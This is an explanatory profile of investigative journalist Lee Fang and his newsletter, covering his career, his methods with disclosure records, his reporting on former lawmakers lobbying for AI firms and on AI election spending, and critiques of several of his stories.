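# Lee Fang's newsletter and its reporting on technology and AI lobbying

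## Who Lee Fang is and what his newsletter does

Lee Fang is an American investigative journalist who reports on how companies, foundations and wealthy individuals use money to shape public policy. Since April 2023 he has published mainly through his newsletter on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. Lobbying over artificial intelligence is a fairly small subject for him compared with pesticides, foreign influence campaigns and party politics.

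### Career

Fang started out in Democratic politics. He was president of the College Democrats at the University of Maryland and interned for two Democratic members of Congress, Stephanie Tubbs Jones and Steny Hoyer. He was also the first intern at Media Matters for America, a progressive media watchdog, according to Razib Khan in *Lee Fang*, a podcast interview about doing investigative work without institutional backing.

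His first reporting job was at ThinkProgress, the news blog of a liberal think tank in Washington, where he covered the political spending of the conservative industrialists Charles and David Koch and of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Ben Smith and Kenneth Vogel of Politico wrote in 2011 that the Koch stories had made him "something of a star on the left", though some of his work from those years was disputed. He left ThinkProgress that November. In 2012 he became a fellow of the Investigative Fund at The Nation Institute, and he wrote regularly for The Nation, a left-wing magazine. He was also senior investigator for United Republic, a group campaigning against money in politics, and started Republic Report, a blog on the same theme. (*Lee Fang*, a contributor page on the progressive news site Common Dreams, gives the blog's name as "Republic Reform".) His book on conservative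 organising, *The Machine*, came out in 2013.

Fang joined The Intercept, an investigative news site, in February 2015. Its editor, Betsy Reed, had edited him at The Nation. In her hiring notice, she described his beat as how powerful interests in Washington use "their money, connections and clout" to win policies that entrench their power. She expected him to cover energy, war and financial regulation, and especially military and intelligence contractors. Since then, his beat has changed less than where he publishes.

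In the spring of 2023, Fang announced on Twitter that he had left The Intercept the month before and would give most of his time to Substack. The explanation in circulation for the move comes from Matt Taibbi, a fellow Substack journalist, rather than from Fang. In a greeting that appears in The Informer Post's *Welcoming Lee Fang to Substack*, Taibbi wrote that Fang's "tendency to hit in both directions" seemed to have complicated his time at The Intercept. This is a friend's interpretation, since Taibbi admires Fang and both had worked on the Twitter Files, a series of stories drawn from Twitter's internal documents after Elon Musk bought the company.

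Fang had quarreled openly with a colleague at The Intercept at least once. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, he posted a Martin Luther King quotation about non-violence and an interview in which a Black protester worried about crime among Black people. His colleague Akela Lacy accused him of racism, and he published a long apology. He stayed for nearly three more years, so the quarrel is unlikely to be the whole reason he left.

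### The newsletter and who pays for it

As of late February 2026, the newsletter mixed free and paid posts, had reached 211 issues, and ranked 126th in one of Substack's charts, according to *Lee Fang*, an entry in Reletter, a directory that advertisers use to find newsletters. Reletter listed it as twice weekly, which seems too high, since it had averaged about 1.4 issues a week since April 2023 and the newest issue was then 17 days old.

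All four of the latest posts in the listing were for paying subscribers, but a paid post usually has a free opening, sometimes a long one. In the free opening of *Pesticide Industry Infiltrates MAHA to Derail Reforms*, Fang (2026) recounts how Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to ban the worst farm chemicals, how the Trump administration took the opposite course, and which former lobbyists now hold regulatory posts. ("MAHA" is Kennedy's slogan, Make America Healthy Again.) The free text stops at the question "What happened?", and readers must subscribe or take up an offer to unlock that one post to read Fang's explanation.

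Reader subscriptions are the only documented source of income. Reletter shows its estimate of the subscriber count only to paying customers, and there is no record of whether other outlets pay Fang for his articles, or how much. Because a private newsletter files no public accounts, nobody can check Fang's finances the way he checks those of nonprofits.

Reletter names Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers technology and national security, as the second author of Fang's newsletter. According to UnHerd's *Lee Fang and Jack Poulson*, Poulson is executive director of an organisation called Tech Inquiry, and Fang is a contributing editor at UnHerd, a British online magazine. The two have shared bylines on a December 2023 article about pro-Israel information campaigns and a May 2025 article about the National Endowment for Democracy, a US-funded body that makes political grants abroad. Both articles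 appear in Poulson's newsletter, *All-Source Intelligence*, which covers AI far more regularly than Fang's does. In the year to July 2025, Poulson wrote about a $142 million drone-warfare contract that had vanished from the public record and about Border Patrol's contracts with the facial recognition firm Clearview AI. Fang also hosts a podcast with the journalist Leighton Woodhouse.

Some of Fang's longer investigations appear at the online outlet RealClearInvestigations, and at least one carried a joint byline for that outlet and Fang's own site. The outlet's 2025 list of his work has eight distinct stories, one of them about AI lobbying. The others concern a covert online campaign, linked to Israel, that urged Iranians to overthrow their government; Jeffrey Epstein's island; the aftermath of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election; American grants to think tanks that supported a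 court's removal of a foreign presidential candidate; civil rights leaders' opposition to a Trump executive order; the warnings that preceded the Los Angeles fires; and the fortune of the financier Jim Simons. The four newsletter posts in Reletter's listing covered pesticides, The New York Times, a House Democrat and unrest in Minnesota. One of these twelve articles is therefore about AI. An outside editor chose some of the twelve and the rest span only a few weeks, so the sample is too rough for the exact share to mean much, but nothing in it suggests that Fang specialises in AI.

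### His politics

Fang criticizes politicians in both parties. The pesticide article accuses a Republican administration of letting industry representatives "flood" into the agencies that regulate them. A few weeks earlier, *Epstein-Linked House Democrat Explores Bid for Virgin Islands Governor* criticized Stacey Plaskett, the Virgin Islands' Democratic delegate to Congress, over her dealings with Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender. Fang doesn't seem to look down on ordinary activists he disagrees with. In a 2013 interview about his book, he said he mostly disagreed with the worldview of grassroots members of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement, but liked spending time with them because "they're just upset about society and they want to do something about it".

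His criticism of identity politics comes from the same suspicion of money. Early in 2026 he accused The New York Times of hiding lobbyists' anger behind a story about race. His subtitle, as Reletter records it, read in part, "The politics of racial representation simply launder unrelated political agendas." Fang objects that talk of representation can serve as cover for a paying client. That is narrower than the usual conservative objection to such talk, though the two often have the same targets.

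Jonathan Chait, a liberal columnist at New York magazine, gave the fullest outside description of Fang when writing about the 2020 quarrel at The Intercept. Chait called Fang left-wing and compared him with Bernie Sanders supporters who attack mainstream liberals for not being populist enough and sometimes for focusing on identity at the expense of class. He put Fang's economic views "well to the left of the Democratic Party" and his views on race and gender comfortably in the middle of the party.

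Conservative outlets now carry Fang's work. His contributor page at The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, has two articles. One is the Simons story, about billionaires who back what the headline calls "woke math", and the other is about lobbyists mobilising against Kennedy's healthy-eating agenda. Both would appeal to the site because one criticises liberal donors and the other opponents of a Trump cabinet member. The selection is better evidence of the site's taste than of a change in Fang's views, since he wrote about lobbyists in much the same way when his publishers were on the left.

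### How he builds a story

A typical Fang article begins with a document, such as a legally required filing, a foundation's tax return, a court exhibit or a leaked email, or sometimes with a recording. His August 2025 article on AI lobbying, *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*, opens with a former senator's promotional video for her new employer before turning to ethics disclosures. Fang uses the document to work out who is paying, then connects the payer to a policy or an office it has reason to care about.

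In its simplest form, Fang's reporting compares an official account with the record. In April 2025 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, announced that Kelsey Barnes had joined her staff as a senior adviser. The announcement mentioned a farm foundation, an earlier stint at the department and service in the Army National Guard, but not Barnes's past as a lobbyist. Ten months later, in *Pesticide and Agribusiness Lobbyists Take Posts Overseeing MAHA Priorities*, Fang pointed out the omission and named Barnes as one of six former lobbyists in senior posts over farm and environmental policy. He set their appointments beside the administration's decisions to reapprove the weedkiller dicamba, drop pesticides from its health plan and delay limits on "forever chemicals" in drinking water. Readers can check the appointments and the decisions, but it is an inference that the appointments led to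 the decisions. An administration keen on deregulation might have reapproved dicamba with other people in those jobs.

In the Plaskett article, Fang reports that a source in the Virgin Islands told him she was considering a run for governor. The governorship matters for policy because the governor appoints the attorney general, and so would have considerable say over Epstein files that remain secret. Fang writes that court documents show Epstein raised money for Plaskett's 2014 campaign, which she won by 737 votes, and he quotes an email in which an Epstein aide called her a friend. One of the looser links in the article is that Plaskett worked at the local economic development agency in the years when it granted Epstein's businesses over $300 million in tax credits, which Fang calls fraudulent, but this does not show that she had any part in the credits.

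### The records he relies on

Much of this work depends on disclosures required by American law. The basic federal record is the lobbying disclosure report, in which lobbyists name the client, the issues they raised and the money the client paid or spent. congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* (2026) reproduces one that shows $50,000 in income for the last three months of 2025 and lists deepfakes, misinformation and "artificial intelligence policy" among the issues. It also lists the lobbyists' earlier government jobs, including one as chief of staff to a congressman. The report names the House and the Senate as the bodies contacted, but it doesn't show which members the lobbyists met or whether the client wanted more or less regulation of AI.

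The wording can be even vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* quotes a lobbying firm that described its work for the chipmaker Nvidia as issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". The reports are more useful in bulk. The consumer group Public Citizen reviewed the 2025 reports and found that more than one in four federal lobbyists were working on AI, according to Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

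Much paid influence doesn't appear in these reports. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), but that total excludes most spending on influencers, public relations, polling and paid grassroots campaigns. It also excludes former lawmakers who give clients strategic advice, which makes it harder to track the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs lobbying or advising the industries they dealt with. Richard Burr, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, now works at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government found in the disclosures. Those records don't show what Burr tells a client in private, or whom a client reaches because of his advice.

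Election spending has different disclosure rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and it must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may engage in politics and generally need not name its donors publicly, which is why critics call such groups "dark money". Political operations often combine the two. Leading the Future, a network that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, includes both kinds of group, so some of its donors can stay anonymous. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reported that the network launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

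A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also give money to super PACs. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) on the opposite side of the AI debate, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Its one confirmed large donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack newsletter. The newsletter also reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors that the group has not named. A super PAC that receives such money can truthfully report the nonprofit as its donor. The public usually cannot trace the money further unless the original donor is also a nonprofit, which must list its grants on its tax return.

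## What he has reported on technology money and AI policy

Fang has written one full article on AI policy, the August 2025 piece about former members of Congress. A longer post from June 2024 covers the technology industry's campaign against antitrust bills. That campaign involved a trade group and an argument about China, both of which later had the same roles in the fight over AI.

### Former lawmakers working for AI companies

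RealClearInvestigations listed the AI article on 13 August 2025. Fang writes in it that the latest disclosure filings show over 500 entities lobbying on AI policy, and that AI firms are hiring hundreds of former government officials. He mentions issues including data centres' water and energy use, government contracts, and federal rules that would override state and local safety laws. He concludes that the firms with the most to gain from AI "are taking control of the policymaking apparatus" to write the rules themselves.

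His evidence is strongest for the individuals he names. He lists nine former members of Congress: five Republicans, three Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat turned independent.

| Former member | Work | Evidence Fang gives |
|---|---|---|
| Kyrsten Sinema | Senior adviser at Hogan Lovells, a law and lobbying firm | The firm's promotional video |
| Laphonza Butler | Consultant to OpenAI | No document named |
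| Richard Burr | Lobbyist for Lazarus AI, which sells to the Defense Department | Lobbying registration |
| Cheri Bustos | Lobbyist for OpenAI, through the firm Mercury | Registration, and a disclosure naming AI policy |
| Kevin Yoder | Lobbyist for Microsoft and BigBear.ai | Registration to lobby on AI |
| William Lacy Clay | Lobbyist for Windward, a maritime AI company | Registration to lobby on AI |
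| Chris Stewart | Lobbyist for Polygraf AI and Virtualitics | Registration to lobby on AI |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for a technology trade group, and earlier for OpenAI | Registrations |
| Jeff Miller | Lobbyist for Palantir, through the firm Ballard Partners | Lobbying registration |

Seven of the nine entries are based on registrations that anyone can look up. Bloomberg Government separately found that Lazarus AI was a client of DLA Piper, the firm where Burr works. Butler and Sinema are weaker examples because Fang describes one as a consultant and the other as an adviser, so the word "lobbyists" in his headline may not strictly fit either. Miller's entry doesn't list the issues he raises for Palantir. Coleman currently works mainly against antitrust bills, though his client now argues that those bills would hurt AI.

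The headline also says former members are "increasingly" taking these jobs, but Fang gives no earlier count for comparison. He also names no source for the "hundreds of former government officials". But the practice is real. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, names four former Biden administration officials whom Anthropic has hired, including Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at the National Security Council, and Joel Meyer, who had worked on AI at the Department of Homeland Security. Some former officials take ordinary company jobs and never register as lobbyists, so a search of lobbying registrations for former members of Congress would miss them.

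The article is short, and Fang quotes no reply from the nine or their clients. His conclusion is a judgement that goes well beyond what the filings show, which is that companies with a stake in AI rules hired people who know Congress. The filings don't identify who wrote any bill, and 500 organisations are unlikely to want the same one. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China and a start-up that wants Pentagon contracts may both lobby "on AI" but have little else in common.

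### How his count compares with others

Fang's figure is a count of organisations. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, reported work on AI in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) estimates that spending on AI lobbying reached a record of about $130 million in 2025.

These figures don't contradict Fang's. Public Citizen reported that software and services companies accounted for 200 corporate clients and 30% of AI lobbyists. If other industries used about as many lobbyists per client, there would have been roughly 670 clients in the whole of 2025. Fang was writing in August from the latest filings, so his "over 500" looks plausible. This check is rough, because a hospital chain probably hires fewer lobbyists than Microsoft does.

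The estimated $130 million works out to about $36,000 for each of the 3,570 lobbyists for the year, which is far too little to pay them all to work full-time on AI. Most of them must have worked on other issues too. Public Citizen's list of the biggest hirers also suggests this. The US Chamber of Commerce comes first with 91 AI lobbyists, ahead of Microsoft (63) and Meta (55), and Intuit, which makes tax software, comes fourth with 51.

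AI lobbying is hard to measure partly because the law has lobbying firms report one total per client each quarter, however many issues they raised. Suppose a company pays $200,000 for work on taxes, trade, privacy and AI. An analyst who counts every dollar in a filing that mentions AI will record $200,000, and another who splits the money evenly among the four issues will record $50,000. The company may have spent only $5,000, on a single AI meeting. Counts of AI lobbyists have the same problem, because a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

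Analysts also have to decide what counts as AI. Public Citizen includes data centres and autonomous vehicles, so its total can include a utility concerned about the power grid. Keyword searches also produce false matches. Hillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, searched for filings on federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, and found that nearly all the matches were irrelevant. Pre-emption became an active AI issue only in mid-2025, and nearly all the earlier filings concerned financial institutions, so a careless count would have included bank lobbying as AI lobbying.

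Eleven Big Tech companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge (2026), the news site that carried Moore's article. This narrower figure avoids the problem of dividing payments, but it measures something different because it covers everything the companies lobbied on.

Lobbying spending has kept rising in 2026. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, according to the Revolving Door Project. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that this was more than the company spent in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported a further spike across the industry in the third quarter.

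### The campaign against antitrust bills

The June 2024 post has better evidence than the AI article. In *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, Fang (2024) reported that three former Trump administration officials had defended the largest technology companies to Congress without mentioning that the industry was paying them. The three were Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser; John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence; and Brian Cavanaugh, a former White House intelligence aide.

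In 2022 they sent a joint letter to congressional leaders about two bills. The Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over which apps people can install on their phones, which lets the two companies take as much as 30% of each transaction. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. They argued that such bills would weaken the American technology industry and that China would welcome them.

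Fang relies mainly on tax disclosures from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The disclosures show that the association paid at least $1,012,500 to American Global Strategies, O'Brien's consulting firm. Fang noted that the association's annual report listed defeating the antitrust bills as a top priority, and that the letter didn't mention the payments. He also found that the association had repeatedly cited O'Brien's warnings about China as if they came from a neutral expert. American Global Strategies didn't respond to his request for comment.

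The documents support the core of this story. A trade group that wanted to defeat the bills paid the firm of a man who publicly opposed them, and the letter to Congress did not mention the payments. The sum went to the firm, so it doesn't show what Ratcliffe or Cavanaugh received. It also doesn't show that O'Brien changed his opinion for money, since a former national security adviser could easily have worried about China without being paid. "Secretly" is a fair word because the letter omitted the payments, though the trade group eventually reported them in public filings.

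Fang describes the payments as part of a larger campaign that approached each party differently. The association spent $77 million in 2022 and hired Global Strategy Group, a polling and consulting firm that advises the Democratic National Committee. The campaign talked to Republicans about national security and jobs. Citing other reports, Fang writes that to win over Democrats, technology companies paid LGBT, Black and Latino organisations to argue that the platforms were good for minorities and that more competition would increase hate speech online. He says the tactics "have so far paid off", because every major technology antitrust bill in Congress had died over the previous four years. The bills did fail, as most bills in Congress do, but he doesn't try to separate the effect of the lobbying from other causes.

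The Star's *Amazon secretly funds new coalition opposing tech regulation* (2022) described similar conduct in the same fight. It reported that the Competitiveness Coalition, which presented itself as a grassroots voice for taxpayers, had received more than $1 million from Amazon without disclosing it. The report relied on three people familiar with the group's finances, whereas Fang had tax records. It doesn't confirm his claims about O'Brien, but it makes it less likely that those payments were an isolated case.

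The trade group appears again in the August 2025 article, as Coleman's current client. He works on its "Don't Break What Works" campaign, which opposes antitrust legislation on the ground that breaking up technology monopolies would harm "American AI innovation". The argument about China has also carried over to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that when Leading the Future, the industry's election network, launched that same month, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

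### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

Fang does not appear to have published a full article on state AI bills, federal efforts to override them, or AI companies' election spending. The August 2025 article covers the override efforts in half a sentence. He also does not appear to have published anything on who funds AI safety advocacy, the organised work for rules or research to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. This second gap is a little surprising, because he often works from foundations' tax returns and has written about rich donors' giving before, as in the Simons story.

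Other outlets have also reported on technology money in AI policy. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. One large funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) discussed Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked in Congress as it considered AI rules. Open Philanthropy is also a donor to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure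 Fund as donors, all with strong ties to effective altruism. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, included Tarbell in a report on groups backed by allies of Anthropic. "Allies" is a loose word here, since money from a person with ties to Anthropic isn't the same as money from the company.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made a much bigger claim in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. Evidence about the groups' funding can't show that they created the public's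 distrust, which might also come from worries about jobs or electricity bills.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

The two main election networks, one on each side of the AI debate, can both be judged by how much an outsider can learn about who gave the money and where it went.

Leading the Future has far more money. By April 2026, it and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC itself took in $25 million in the first quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), it sent $10 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and had $31.5 million left. A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the money would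 help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. The newsletter Citation Needed's spending tracker lists American Mission as raising $250,000 and spending $16.3 million. The public can still trace the source of most of the difference, because American Mission's main funder, Leading the Future, must name its own donors.

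Some of the network's money is harder to trace. When Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million, its super PACs had disclosed $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. The other $75 million could be pledges that donors hadn't yet paid or gifts to a nonprofit, and the public can't tell which. The tracker lists a 501(c)(4) affiliate that doesn't publicly report its finances.

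The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had put over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, the committees named their donors but hid the consultants and advertisers they paid.

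Undisclosed advertising may also be part of the industry's campaign. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labeled an ad and mentioned Build American AI, a dark money group connected to Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, inferred most of the payments from the pattern of posts.

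On the other side, Public First Action has less money, and its original donors are harder to identify. Early coverage, including Sludge's, treated Anthropic's $20 million gift as super PAC money. Transformer later reported that a condition on the gift keeps it out of federal elections. Public First Action can still pay for advertisements about policy. One of its campaigns said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. That doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax law, because the campaign didn't tell anyone how to vote.

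Anthropic's executives and employees can give without that condition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May 2026 to Public First, one of three super PACs tied to the nonprofit, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios found that Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and had $494,000 left at the end of the quarter. Mission Local reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that Amodei and his employees gave to the same pro-regulation committees, while donations from people at OpenAI were split. Employees of both companies gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate whose state AI safety bill OpenAI's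 leaders had opposed.

The nonprofit is less open than its super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for keeping its donors' names private while attacking its opponents' money. Public First Action's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, replied, without answering the question about donors, that the group was working for safeguards in "an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy".

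Each side has a different disclosure problem. An outsider can name the people behind most of Leading the Future's reported super PAC money but may struggle to find out whom its affiliates paid. With Public First Action, an outsider can often trace the money only to the nonprofit, not to its donors. The industry network has much more money, and of the 28 candidates it backed in the 2026 primaries, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters when CNBC counted.

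In his August 2025 article, Fang lists Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, as a lobbyist for two AI companies and counts him among the former members of Congress working "for AI interests". But Stewart also co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for the kind of regulation that Leading the Future was set up to stop.

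## How well his reporting has held up

Fang's entry for Stewart is accurate, but a reader relying on it would guess wrong about what Stewart wants from AI policy. Most serious complaints about Fang's work are similar. His critics usually accept that the documents are real but argue that he concludes too much from them.

The best case for Fang is that he finds records that powerful organisations would rather not discuss, and that these records tend to prove accurate. In 2010, a business lobby's fundraising forms supported his account over that of its chief lobbyist. In 2022, he obtained emails connecting the Pentagon to a covert network that outside researchers had found but could not firmly attribute. When Americans for Prosperity, a political group funded by the Kochs, called him a liar in a post, a recording contradicted the group, according to PR Watch's *Koch's Americans for Prosperity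 Fails in Effort to Smear Critic*.

The strongest criticism of Fang is that he often claims more than his documents support, and that politicians then exaggerate his claims further. Democrats built a campaign theme on one of his articles, and House Republicans used another to target academics.

### Four claims that a story about money can make

Both cases are easier to judge after separating four claims that this kind of reporting tends to conflate. Fang's 2024 story about Robert O'Brien, whose firm took money from a technology trade group while he opposed antitrust bills, is a useful example.

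- A payment happened. One reliable document can establish this, and Fang had the trade group's tax disclosures.
- The payer chose someone who already agreed. This also takes evidence of what O'Brien thought about the bills, or about China, before the money arrived.
- The payment changed what the recipient said. Now a reporter needs some reason to think that O'Brien would otherwise have said something different or kept quiet. A sudden reversal would help, as would a draft that the client had edited.
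- What the recipient said is false. No financial record can show this. Whether the bills would have helped China depends on the bills and on China, and O'Brien could have taken the money and still been right.

Money that changes what people say is easy to confuse with money given to people who already agreed with the funder, because either way the recipients say what the funder likes to hear. An old complaint about Fang is that he treats a financial tie as a rebuttal. In October 2011, Business Insider accused him in a headline of trying to smear critics of the Occupy Wall Street protests by tying them to a hedge fund manager. Even a well-documented tie would not show that the critics were wrong about the protests.

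### Foreign dues at the Chamber of Commerce

In October 2010, a month before the midterm elections, Fang reported for ThinkProgress that foreign companies' membership dues to the US Chamber of Commerce went into the general account that also paid for its advertising. Truthout reprinted the article as *Foreign-Funded “US” Chamber of Commerce Running Partisan Attack Ads*. The Chamber is a 501(c)(6), a trade association that can spend on elections without naming its donors, and it had promised to spend $75 million that year.

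Some foreign money reached the Chamber through the US-Bahrain Business Council, which was an office of the Chamber under its bylaws. The council's membership form had instructions for companies to send their money directly to the Chamber. Fang estimated that the foreign firms on the council's board, including a state-owned oil company, paid well over $100,000 a year. A similar council for India brought in more than $200,000. He argued that money is fungible, so foreign dues in the general account helped make the advertising possible whatever internal controls the Chamber had. Citing unnamed legal experts, he wrote that the Chamber was "likely skirting" the ban on foreign money in American elections.

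That argument depends on stricter rules for mixed accounts than the ones that exist. *The Chamber and Foreign Contributions* (Novak, 2010), published by FactCheck.org, cites a 1992 opinion in which the Federal Election Commission let the American subsidiary of a Japanese company give to candidates in Hawaii, provided that a "reasonable accounting method" showed it had enough money from other sources to cover the gifts. If the same test applied to the Chamber, it would have needed enough American money to pay for $75 million of advertising. Its annual budget was about $200 million, and the largest total of foreign dues that ThinkProgress documented was $885,000, less than half of one per cent, so it would have had enough even if the real figure were twenty times higher. But the Chamber refused to explain its accounting to Novak, so this doesn't prove that it followed the rules.

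Democrats went further than Fang had. The activist group MoveOn told supporters flatly that foreign corporations were funding some of the $75 million and asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Chamber of Commerce under fire for campaign finance*. The Democratic National Committee said in an advertisement that "it appears" foreign money had been used to influence elections. Barack Obama was a little more careful, saying that a large group paying for advertisements regularly took in foreign money, which was true. His adviser David Axelrod, asked on television whether the dues had paid for the advertisements, answered "I don't know", according to The Washington Times (2010).

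In FactCheck.org's *Foreign Money?*, Jackson (2010) applied the site's best-known verdict, "little basis in fact", only to the Democrats' version of the claim, that foreign corporations were secretly and illegally paying for the campaign. Jackson described Fang's "likely" as speculation. Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times criticised Fang's article more directly, writing that it gave no evidence that anyone had used the overseas money in American campaigns. In a passage that PBS quoted, he also found little evidence that collecting such dues was improper or even unusual.

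Fang's side had a good reply on one point. The Chamber's chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, had told the Times that its foreign affiliates paid less than $100,000 in total. *How the Chamber Gets its Foreign Money*, from ThinkProgress's parent organisation, the Center for American Progress Action Fund, objected that this figure covered only overseas chambers of commerce and left out companies that paid the Chamber directly. A Chamber spokeswoman confirmed to Jackson that such companies existed. When Josten then said that the business councils were "completely unaffiliated with us", ThinkProgress's *Chamber's Latest Lie* quoted the Chamber's website, which placed the Bahrain council under its "administrative aegis". Fang told International Business Times that the $885,000, from over 80 companies, was only a partial count.

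Fang was right about how the money came in, and the Chamber's lobbyist was misleading about it. But none of the replies showed that foreign dues had paid for an advertisement. "Foreign-Funded" was also a strong word for a headline about an organisation that, as far as anyone had shown, got only a small share of its budget from abroad.

### The Homeland Security story

Fang's weakest well-known article is "Truth Cops", which he wrote with Ken Klippenstein about the Department of Homeland Security's work on false information online. The Intercept published it in October 2022. The story doesn't involve payments, but it has a similar gap, because it is much easier to document that officials contacted a social media company than to show that the contact changed what the company did.

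Fang told Democracy Now! (2022) that the department was moving "to police online discourse". In *Bullshit Reporting*, Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, checked Fang and Klippenstein's article against its own documents and found several serious problems. The article said an advisory committee wanted the department's cybersecurity agency to "closely monitor" many kinds of media and "take steps to halt" false information. Neither phrase was in the committee's report, which recommended measures such as public awareness campaigns and help for election officials.

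The article also mentioned that platforms had acted on 35% of nearly 4,800 flagged items, just after a sentence about the government flagging posts. A research project at Stanford, not the government, had flagged the items. The platforms removed 13% of them, labeled 21% and did nothing about 65%. Because of the ambiguity, the libertarian magazine Reason later told its readers that the government had reported all of them.

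The Intercept issued one correction, on 2 November. A Microsoft executive who had once worked at the Department of Homeland Security had texted one of its officials that platforms "have got to get comfortable with gov't", but the article briefly said that a department official had sent the text to Microsoft. The Intercept blamed an editing error. The mistake mattered because it made a private executive's frustration look like government pressure.

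Parts of the article have held up. Officials passed complaints to Twitter, including one about a self-described parody account with 56 followers, and Facebook had a special portal for government reports. Masnick added an update conceding that a few of the meeting minutes had not been public. But the emails to Twitter carried a disclaimer that the agency did not seek the ability to remove anything, and Masnick saw no evidence that Twitter took the accounts down. The documents support the claim that officials wanted more influence over platforms, but not that they were deciding what Americans could read.

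The political scientist Henry Farrell thought The Intercept should take the article down. In *Disinformation and the Intercept* (2023), he argued that the article had become a foundation for House Republicans' investigation of academics who study disinformation, several of whom had suffered harassment. He disclosed that he is on friendly terms with three of those academics. He also wrote that Fang had defended the article on Twitter mostly by accusing critics of similar faults. The blog Jabberwocking pointed out that ProPublica, another investigative outlet, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same subject, reporting that the Biden administration had given in to Republicans and retreated from fighting election falsehoods.

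### Twitter and the Pentagon

Less than two months later, Fang published a much better supported story, his first from the Twitter Files. *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, the version he republished in his newsletter a year later, starts with a July 2017 email to Twitter from an official at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The official listed 52 Arabic-language accounts and asked for special treatment. Twitter staff added an exemption tag to the accounts the same day. The tag gave them most of the benefits of verification, including protection from the automated systems that flag spam and abuse, without the visible blue tick.

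The official had promised that the accounts would be openly American. Many later deleted any mention of the US government, and some posed as ordinary users. One account promoted the accuracy of American drone strikes in Yemen.

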